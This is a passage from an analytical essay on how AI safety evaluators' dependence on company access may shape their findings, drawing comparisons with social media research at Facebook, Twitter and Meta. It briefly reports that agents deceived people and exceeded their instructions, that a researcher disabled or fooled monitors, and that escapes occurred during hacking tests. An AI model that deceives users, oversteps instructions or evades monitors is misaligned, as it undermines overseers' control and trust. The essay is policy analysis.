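In the earlier model of self-censorship, embedding can raise the pressure to keep quiet. Suppose it doubles the value of future access from 40 units to 80, while the perceived risk of losing that access stays at 5 per cent. The expected loss from publishing rises from 2 to 4, so an evaluator would now withhold a finding worth 3 that it would previously have published. But internal records might turn that finding from a suspicion into a documented case worth 6, which the evaluator would still publish. Embedding therefore increases self-censorship most for findings that remain ambiguous even with better access.

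Personal relationships could add to the pressure. The evaluators will spend weeks or months among people whose cooperation they need. Some might later want to work at the company, or already have friends who do. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and these two evidently did not become uncritical employees. But the prospect of a job also gives evaluators another reason not to antagonise a company.

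The right to disclose the limits a company sets partly offsets an evaluator's dependence on that company. For example, two evaluators might both report no sign of deception, but one might disclose that OpenAI granted all eight of its requests, and the other that OpenAI refused three, including one for transcripts from the last month of training. Readers would rightly trust the first report more, but they couldn't tell the difference if evaluators weren't allowed to disclose refusals.

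Disclosure also gives the company a reason not to refuse requests, so it might grant more of them. A contract that expressly allows an evaluator to list its constraints protects the evaluator too, because the company can less easily treat the list as a betrayal. But the company can still decline to renew the contract. Apollo is the first real test of this. Meinke told the public about a limit on access within weeks, as the right to speak about constraints should allow, and OpenAI's head of research publicly rebuked him for it. If Apollo's access widens, other evaluators will learn that speaking up can work. If the pilot ends early or OpenAI doesn't renew it, they may conclude that it doesn't, whatever the actual reason.

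Evaluators also have some bargaining power because OpenAI needs them. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate leading models and that the industry can stay safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. A public walkout by one of the four would weaken that argument and strengthen the case for laws on independent verification. This gives OpenAI a reason to tolerate criticism, at least while legislators are paying attention.

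Transluce will soon face the tension between access and candour. Its six weeks end in January 2027, and it hopes to begin a broader assessment early that year on terms it has not finalised with OpenAI. It will therefore probably be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company for deeper access. Signing the second agreement before OpenAI sees the first report would remove much of the pressure to soften that report.

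## What happened to social media research that relied on platform access?

Social media researchers depended on companies for access years before AI evaluators did. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter kept the records of what their users saw. Outsiders needed accounts or data services that the companies could close, and in several cases the companies later closed them. Facebook also ran a large joint study with academics, who had more control over publication than METR had over its reports on OpenAI's models.

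### The accounts behind the Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. To check Facebook's public archive of political ads independently, they built Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the ads Facebook showed them and information on how advertisers had targeted each one. Edelson told a congressional committee that data from 16,000 volunteers showed the archive was missing more than 100,000 ads (*Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, 2021).

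Facebook's terms banned scraping, the automated collection of data from its pages. In October 2020 the company told the researchers to stop within 45 days. They carried on, and Facebook disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote that the extension had collected data about users who had neither installed it nor consented, and that an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to protect people's privacy. Clark also wrote that Facebook had offered the researchers an alternative data set, which they declined.

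Two days later, Levine (2021), who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, contradicted part of this in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, telling Facebook's chief executive that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Edelson testified that the people who had not consented were paying advertisers, whose ads were already public, and that Mozilla's security engineers had found no privacy problems in the extension. According to reports cited in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2021), the alternative data set covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people.

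Privacy is a good reason to be wary of scraping, since a tool that records one person's feed could also capture posts by friends who never agreed to take part. But the evidence suggests that this tool did little harm. Facebook's motive is less clear. The Knight Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020), a page the institute later updated, points out that the closure came hours after Edelson told Facebook that her team was studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suggestive but does not prove retaliation, because the institute represents both researchers and Facebook had been objecting to the extension for about a year.

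The extension kept working after Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, but they lost two approved services that ran through those accounts: programmatic access to Facebook's ad archive, and CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation and the Capitol riot. Facebook's penalty for one project therefore interrupted others. An AI company would likewise interrupt a researcher's other work if it closed their only account over a jailbreaking experiment.

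A safe harbour might have prevented this. In 2018 the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, proposed that Facebook change its terms to protect public-interest journalism and research. More than 200 researchers supported the idea in an open letter the next year. Facebook discussed the proposal with the institute, then rejected it.

### Twitter's prices and the end of CrowdTangle

Twitter cut off researchers without accusing them of breaking any rules. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access to its API. Researchers had been able to get a 10 per cent sample of all tweets, about a billion a month, at low cost. According to a protest letter republished by Common Dreams (2023), the most expensive new package would supply 80 per cent fewer tweets at about 400 times the price. That package cost $210,000 a month. According to Nieman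 Lab, a researcher could get 10,000 tweets for $100 a month.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigned against the change, surveyed researchers before the new prices took effect, and respondents listed more than 250 projects at risk. Later in 2023, Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* reported on another survey by the coalition, which found that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. A survey of 168 research groups, possibly the same one, found that about 60 per cent of projects were affected, according to notes on snurb.info from a conference talk.

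People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer the surveys, and a project that moves to another platform may still produce something useful. The surveys also covered only existing projects, so they missed students who would have studied Twitter but never proposed it after seeing the prices.

In the coalition's survey, 104 of 167 respondents were also concerned about legal action over their data or findings, Dang reported for Reuters. X, formerly Twitter, had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case, finding that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. A lawsuit is open coercion rather than soft capture, so the survey can't show how much researchers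 would have worried if X had only raised its prices.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, despite protests from researchers and nonprofits (Ortutay, 2024). Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which it said would provide high-quality data, help it comply with new transparency rules and meet its privacy and security standards. Applicants had to come from "qualified academic or nonprofit institutions", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). Commercial newsrooms, which had used CrowdTangle heavily, did not fit that description.

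In a May 2024 survey of 36 respondents from 34 organisations, 88 per cent said Meta's closure of CrowdTangle would affect them (Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*). Because the sample was so small, the change in who could get data is better evidence of the closure's effect. Meta still allowed outside research on its platforms, but it replaced a widely shared tool with one whose users had to apply. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026 when it gave the less restricted version of its Fable model only to selected organisations.

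### How academics and Meta shared control of the election study

Outsiders can use public posts to study what people write on Facebook, but these posts don't show whether Facebook changes what people believe. People choose whom to follow, so those who see extreme posts may already have held extreme views. The cleanest test is to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. This is very hard to do without the platform's help.

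Facebook had already tried sharing data through Social Science One, a research consortium it co-founded. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes how the company accidentally left out US users with no detectable political affiliation, almost half the total, from data it had given to at least 110 researchers. The researchers had to re-examine their work.

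In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work more closely with academics on research into that year's US presidential election. The founders of Social Science One recommended two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who assembled a team of 17. The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe it and report on whether the academics stayed independent. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner described how the company and the academics divided control.

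| Matter | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took no payment | Paid for the study |
| Research design | Had control within Meta's limits | Could refuse on legal or privacy grounds, and did not allow experiments with newly invented features |
| Raw data | Had no direct access, but checked code and watched some analyses on a shared screen | Held the data |
| Analysis and text | Had the final say | Staff co-wrote the papers, but Meta could not block results |
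| Publicity | Hired their own press team | Issued its own statement |

The researchers also preregistered their studies, filing their analysis plans publicly before they had the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the convenient one. Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that preregistration protects only part of the process, because a company can still influence the questions and the data before anyone writes a plan.

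### What the study found

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Showing people posts in chronological order changed what they saw but had little effect on their attitudes. Removing reshared posts reduced political knowledge without reducing polarisation, the hostility or distance between political camps. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) was similarly reassuring about posts from people and pages that shared a user's politics.

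In another of the project's experiments, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some users $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote, and a comparison group $25 to leave for one week. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that the longer break reduced political participation, mainly online, but had effects close to zero on polarisation and turnout. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, although that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

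These experiments were large, and their null results are evidence about a few weeks in one unusually heated election. They can't show what years of social media use do to people, or what would happen if everyone stopped using it at the same time.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings and judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. But in *Science* he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it should not be a model for future collaborations.

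Wagner's reservations were mostly about problems that the academics' final say could not fix. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew. In one case, academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was working with. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

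Meta's staff also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed, and as a result the first round of headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner acknowledged an innocent explanation for the recommendation, which is that experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. An assistant professor whose tenure case depended on a slower paper, a broad description of the information on Facebook, had to wait.

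Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, then wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg's statement went beyond what the papers showed, and *Science* objected to it too. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out. It held back when Stroud and Tucker protested, but they couldn't change the company's interpretation.

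### The news feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first papers compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a chronological feed in an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. More than a year after it appeared, outside researchers challenged the comparison in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper had not reported these changes. After the election, the untrustworthy share of the news that users viewed fell by about 24 per cent.

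The 2023 paper found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Untrustworthy news was at its lower level on 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 per cent on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by roughly 32 per cent rather than 40.9.

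This estimate is crude, partly because Bagchi and colleagues used a different measure of trustworthiness and could not date most of the changes. It also leaves out polarisation. If the emergency measures made Facebook calmer than usual, the experiment may have underestimated the ordinary algorithm's effect on people's attitudes.

The 2023 paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Heiss and Freiling report that the study team later acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected its findings. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). The journal's editors did this to make the caveat more prominent to readers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

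Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an urgent reason to limit election lies. But while preregistration bound the researchers, Meta did not have to register changes to the product they were studying. Even the critics relied on Meta's data, using a set of links viewed on Facebook that the company had shared with academics and had not updated since 2022.

The same difficulty affects the project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which found that most people saw little content from sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods. For about three months, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, and none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research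 finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) praises the study but notes that it counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta staff. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there in the same form.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

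Platforms mainly justified their limits on access by citing user privacy, while AI companies cite misuse and trade secrets. Academics can study polarisation without learning anyone's name, so a platform can protect privacy by removing identifying details, asking users for consent or letting approved staff run the analysis. The EU has since given vetted researchers a legal right to some platform data on similar conditions. But evaluators can't measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities if those capabilities have been removed. A helpful-only version given to an evaluator could cause harm outside the study, as the escapes during the 2026 hacking tests showed. AI companies therefore have a stronger case for controlling the conditions of the most sensitive tests, but not for controlling the conclusions.

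AI researchers also have more ways to produce their own evidence. Anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a public model, whereas a social media researcher can't recreate what millions of people saw last year. AI researchers can also run open-weight models themselves, and no major platform offers an equivalent copy of itself. Social media researchers have found some ways around these limits. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) discusses an experiment that reordered people's feeds according to how much partisan hostility the posts contained, which affected polarisation. Meta's study had null findings, but it changed the feed in a different way, so the contrast is not evidence that Meta's involvement biased the study. AI researchers lose these advantages when a company never releases a model, and are then about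 as dependent as the election team was.

Wagner's observations about information apply most directly to evaluators working inside AI companies. Even if Apollo is free to publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI, it could miss a record because it did not know to ask for it. Letting Apollo search the records itself would help more than another promise about editorial control.

AI evaluators can more easily avoid the problem that changing feeds pose for social media researchers. A platform's feed depends on what people post each day, but an AI company can give an evaluator a fixed version of a model and a dated list of changes to its safeguards. Evaluators have to insist on this because a company can weaken a model's answers without telling the person testing it, as Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable showed.

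AI evaluators would also have to work much faster. The first election papers appeared almost three years after the experiments began. OpenAI plans to close API access to the original GPT-5 sixteen months after its release, so a collaboration that took as long as the election study would publish its findings long after other researchers had lost the access they needed to check them.

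## Has access dependence been shown to distort AI safety research?

No public evidence shows that dependence on AI companies made the conclusion of a published safety evaluation wrong. However, METR has said that its relationships with companies influenced how it ran a major assessment. Evaluators' own statements are the best evidence of how dependence affects them, because they have generally worked without an observer like Michael Wagner, who watched academics and Meta work together on the 2020 election study.

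Dependence could distort research by changing what researchers report or what they study. Changes in what they study are easier to document because researchers often explain why they left something out.

### What METR said about its own report

The strongest evidence is in METR's Frontier Risk Report. After studying the internal AI agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report on these terms:

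| Term | What the company could do | What readers could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | Leave for any reason before approving the release of its information | Whether another company had taken part and left |
| Redaction | Remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself | What was missing, unless METR judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| One week's notice | Comment on a draft that was not yet final | Which minor edits followed from a company's comments |
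| No veto | Nothing to block the public report | – |

The lack of a veto was a clear improvement on the approval clause that had covered METR's GPT-5 report. But METR cited the silent exit as an example of how its need for good relationships had shaped the design. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and the text did not note the removals. METR also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

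METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". This is a sound editorial rule if METR applied it equally to flattering claims, but METR did not say whether it had. If a draft contained ten weak claims that flattered the companies and ten that didn't, cutting two of the first group and six of the second would make the report more favorable to the companies, even though every cut was defensible.

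Avoiding comparisons may have mattered more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes the companies' systems for monitoring agents as variable in quality. If readers can't tell whose system is worst, that company faces less pressure to improve it. Comparisons can be unfair, though, because companies may share different amounts of information. A public ranking might also have discouraged some of them from taking part again.

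METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these influences. Its case depends on the influences having affected only marginal material. It said that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also argued in the *Progress Report* that its broad access let it state the extent of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

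This defence is plausible, but the people who decided what was marginal also wanted to keep good relationships with the companies. Outsiders can't check their decisions without the private reports. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR's statement covers one exercise by one organisation. Evaluators that don't disclose their relationships with AI companies may have compromised more or less than METR did.

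### A study that left out closed models

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) provides direct evidence that the need for permission can change what researchers study. It examines how the wording of instructions affects red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The researchers asked several AI organisations for permission to test their closed models, received no response and left those models out. Their main targets were five open-weight models, and they repeated parts of the study on one proprietary family of models that they had permission to test.

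The researchers acknowledged that this limited their choice of models and said they preferred a narrower study to proceeding without permission. The study became narrower without any company having to refuse or threaten them. The companies may simply have missed the unanswered requests, but the paper still contains less evidence about the closed models that many people use.

The paper's conclusions may be correct for the models it tested, and the extra tests on a proprietary family make them more convincing. The distortion is in which models the paper covered. Readers can see this because the researchers explained their choice of models. They would have had less reason to explain it if they had expected a refusal and never asked for access.

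### Studies of who controls evaluations

Adan and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in who controls the resources that evaluations need. Their framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers who designs an evaluation and who controls the computing, data, funding and models it uses. Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, and adequacy covers whether they suit the evaluation's purpose. Independence is the ability to choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, and publish the results without anyone else's approval.

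Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 for eligibility and included 12 projects. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They also informally contacted people from several projects to check their reading of the documents.

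| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Multilingual joint test; two medical studies | None in the joint test; not assessed in the medical studies |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | Partial |
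| African team | Shared | Lelapa's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird and SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | None needed | Two reviews that ran no models | Only over their own analysis |

The two projects with high independence were inexpensive. Sunbird, a Ugandan group, studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, paid for by a philanthropic grant. SAfriSenti, which analysed sentiment in South African languages, used university hardware, some rented machines and volunteers who labelled the data. Testing whether a company's unreleased model could deceive its users, which neither project attempted, would require the company's cooperation no matter how much hardware a university had.

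The link between infrastructure and independence is less informative than it looks because the coding rules partly build it in. Any team that depended on infrastructure someone else could withdraw received a rating of "partial", so a team relying on a company's credits could not receive the highest rating even if it published scathing results about that company. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a documented pattern, "not a statistical result".

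They also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three international joint tests held in 2024 and 2025. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third test. In every test, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the three.

Canada's position suggests that national wealth does not fully explain who runs the tests. It is unclear from the records whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models, since either might have agreed to specialise in something else. Work marked "not documented" may still have happened, because the published reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail.

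The third exercise points to a possible drawback of this arrangement. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya, which worked on Kiswahili, had to rely on scoring tools that others had built. The people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools. The records do not show that this caused the errors, and automated scorers might have performed poorly in these languages whoever controlled them.

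Adan and colleagues assessed who controlled the work, not whether anyone softened a finding. Many of the outside institutions in their sample were governments and universities, so the results are not specifically about dependence on AI companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did estimate how unequal access could change a model's score, but it was about companies' access to a benchmark.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

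Auditors follow such rules partly because outsiders can rarely tell whether a friendship influenced a particular decision. METR's failure to meet them is therefore a good reason to check its work more carefully, but it is not evidence that METR changed a finding.

### How much fear has anyone measured?

Several works report that researchers feel pressure, but they offer little data on how common it is. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), citing an earlier source, reports that developers have targeted AI researchers for their work and that some researchers were told to redact parts of their findings. It does not say how many people were affected or whether the redactions removed dangerous information. Being told to redact findings also differs from self-censorship, which requires no instruction.

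*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter with more than 350 signatories as a response to researchers' need for permission from developers. The letter is evidence of substantial support for a safe harbour, but not of how many signatories had avoided a project, because people can sign out of principle or to help a colleague.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that critical media coverage may also follow when companies or assessors report safety incidents, which could lead companies to hide information and assessors to soften their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Both groups give reasons why researchers might hold back, but neither measured how often they do.

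The closest evidence is still the informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues summarised in 2024, but those discussions can't show whether 5 per cent of researchers hold back or half do.

### Critical findings and renewed access

Evaluators have also published findings that companies would probably have preferred to avoid, and companies have then given some of them more access.

In its critical May 2026 review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the company's evidence alone. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR published two further assessments on 5 November.

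In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This criticism was more serious than a complaint about presentation because it concerned Anthropic's judgement about its own safety policy.

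METR also pointed out a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

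Readers still saw little of the evidence behind METR's wider assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, although some redactions were hard to explain without revealing the redacted information. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism of its conclusions, but weaker evidence that outsiders could check whether METR's criticism was strong enough.

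OpenAI also continued to work with critics. The table sets out three cases in which access followed criticism.

| Evaluator and company | Earlier criticism | Later access | Another reason for the company to grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic | METR's May 2026 review found the evidence in a risk report inadequate | Employee-like access, announced in October | Anthropic had publicly promised to bring in evaluators |
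| METR and OpenAI | METR published a detailed investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 | An agreement in November to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI had made a similar promise |
| Apollo and OpenAI | Apollo said in September 2026 that current outside access was insufficient | A four-month pilot, announced in November | Apollo was asking for something OpenAI had already promised |

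Apollo Research criticised the industry's testing arrangements in general, so OpenAI had less reason to take offence than if Apollo had accused it of concealing a danger. Mowshowitz noted that the pilots gave less access than OpenAI had promised, so a company can keep working with a critic and still limit what the critic sees.

The Frontier Risk Report also contained unflattering findings. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, and the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the equivalent of an AI model's written reasoning. That qualification helps Anthropic, but it also makes the finding more accurate.

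### Why neither list settles the matter

METR's admission shows that its relationships with the companies affected its decisions, but not whether they changed its report's conclusions. Without those relationships, METR might have reached the same conclusion about rogue deployments but worded it less diplomatically. Finding out would require comparing its report with one written from the same evidence by people who did not need the companies' cooperation.

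The list of critical reports has a different weakness, because it leaves out the favourable ones. Suppose independent evaluators reach unfavourable conclusions in 60 per cent of assessments, and evaluators who fear losing access do so in 40 per cent. An unfavourable report is then only 1.5 times as likely from independent evaluators as from those who fear losing access. If the evaluators seemed equally likely to belong to either group beforehand, one unfavourable report would raise the probability that they were independent from 50 to 60 per cent.

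Ten reports, six of them unfavourable, would raise it to only 69 per cent. Even that assumes the public sees all ten.

In its company-reviewed reports up to June 2026, METR never called a model too dangerous to use or release. The record would look the same whether the models were safe enough or the evaluators held back such a conclusion because of the consequences of publishing it.

Renewed access does not settle the question either. To keep the promises they had made that autumn, the companies needed credible evaluators, and they may treat critics differently when there is less public attention. It is also impossible to tell whether METR or Apollo would have received broader access if they had been less critical.

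An evaluator who lost access after criticising a company might be unable to talk about it because of a confidential contract, so the absence of public complaints is weak evidence that companies never retaliate. A complaint would not prove retaliation either, since the company might have declined to renew the agreement because the work was poor or its security needs had changed.

### Comparing evaluations with and without company access

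The most direct test would compare evaluations of the same model by people with and without company access. Both groups would need to study the same version at about the same time and agree in advance what counted as an unfavourable conclusion. Graders would then classify the conclusions without knowing which group wrote each report.

A difference between the reports of groups with and without access would not by itself show that dependence had softened them. The group with access might be more reassuring because it had seen the company's safeguards, or more alarmed because it had found a flaw that outsiders could not see. To separate the effects of information and dependence, researchers could have a second team, with no wish to work for or with the company, read the same evidence after an evaluator finished and write its own verdict. If second teams were consistently harsher, their independence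 would be a more likely explanation than better information.

This comparison requires evaluators to share their evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that they should publish as much of it as possible so that outside scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so it would be easier for a second team to scrutinise METR's interpretation than to repeat its analysis.

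An experiment could also directly reduce some evaluators' dependence. For example, 40 evaluators could receive identical access to a model, with a lottery guaranteeing 20 of them access to the next two models whatever they publish. Any consistent difference between the groups' reports would be due to the guarantee or to chance. Companies might hesitate to guarantee access to people they had not worked with, but they could keep the right to exclude anyone who broke the security rules.

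Such studies would need many reports. Suppose that 60 per cent of evaluations without company access are unfavourable, against 40 per cent of those with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of reports needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

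The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.5 is the average of the two rates. Detecting a smaller difference requires a far larger sample.

| Unfavourable reports with access | Unfavourable reports without access | Reports needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 45% | 55% | 392 |

Of the fifteen evaluation reports on METR's list, mentioned earlier, twelve came from partnerships with developers and three were assessments without company involvement. Even if all three of those assessments were unfavourable, a standard statistical test would detect a difference between the groups only if no more than three of the twelve partnership reports were unfavourable. The groups also covered different companies' models, so a difference could reflect the models themselves.

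The calculation assumes that reports are independent, but reports by the same evaluator probably resemble each other. If each evaluator wrote ten reports with a correlation of 0.2 between their conclusions, the study would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many reports, or about 272 per group. That would require 28 evaluators in each group, which is a lot for such a small field.

A study would need fewer reports if it paired evaluators, one with access and one without, to assess the same models. If the two agreed in 70 per cent of cases, about 57 pairs would be enough to detect the difference between 40 and 60 per cent favourable reports, before allowing for repeated work by the same people. Researchers could also score reports on a scale from reassuring to alarming, which preserves more information than dividing them into favourable and unfavourable.

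### Following researchers when their access changes

Another approach is to follow the same researchers before and after they gain or lose access. Suppose the share of papers critical of the company rises from 30 to 45 per cent among researchers who lose access, and from 30 to 40 per cent over the same period among similar researchers who keep it. New models or a change in public mood may explain 10 points of the first group's rise, and the loss of access might explain the other 5.

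If a company ends a researcher's access because they have become more critical, losing access did not cause their later criticism. The most useful cases are therefore those in which many people lose access at once for a reason unrelated to their work, such as the end of a credit programme. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is one such case, so researchers could compare the topics later studied by people who relied on it and by similar colleagues who used open-weight models.

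The closure would mainly reveal an effect on which topics researchers study, because users are losing a tool, not necessarily their relationship with OpenAI. METR's move to employee-like access at Anthropic could reveal an effect on its conclusions. Researchers could compare changes in METR's reports on Anthropic with changes in its reports on other companies. With only one evaluator, though, they could not rule out that METR's conclusions changed because it found something different.

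### Asking researchers anonymously

Surveys can measure self-censorship that leaves no trace in published work. Ithaka S+R, which studies higher education, asked US academics whether state laws had affected their research and received 4,003 responses (*Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices*). Some of these laws restrict what public institutions can teach or promote about "divisive concepts", such as certain ideas about race and sex. Twenty per cent of all respondents said they had avoided certain topics because of state laws, compared with 29 per cent of those in states with these restrictions (*The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*).

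The rate in the other states must therefore have been below 20 per cent. Comparing people with different levels of exposure is more informative than asking only those who have complained. A law is a public threat with official penalties, so the figures don't measure how often AI researchers worry about losing a company's goodwill. But the survey shows that thousands of researchers will answer questions about topics they have avoided.

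A similar survey of AI safety researchers could ask whether, in the past year, they had dropped a question, softened a finding or delayed a paper because they were worried about their access. It could compare researchers who have pre-release access, company credits, ordinary accounts or only open-weight models. It would also need to include former researchers, because the most discouraged may have left the field.

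Survey respondents are hard to keep anonymous in a field this small, where testing unreleased models for biological risks at a nonprofit might be enough to identify someone. One solution is a list experiment, in which half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have softened a finding to protect my access". If the average is 1.80 in the first group and 2.05 in the second, about 25 per cent of respondents have softened a finding to protect their access, and nobody has had to admit it individually.

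This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 people in each group and typical variation of about one statement between respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from below zero to 53 per cent. A direct question would give a narrower interval, but people might not answer it honestly. Using both methods would at least show whether the results were very different.

### Keeping a public log of requests

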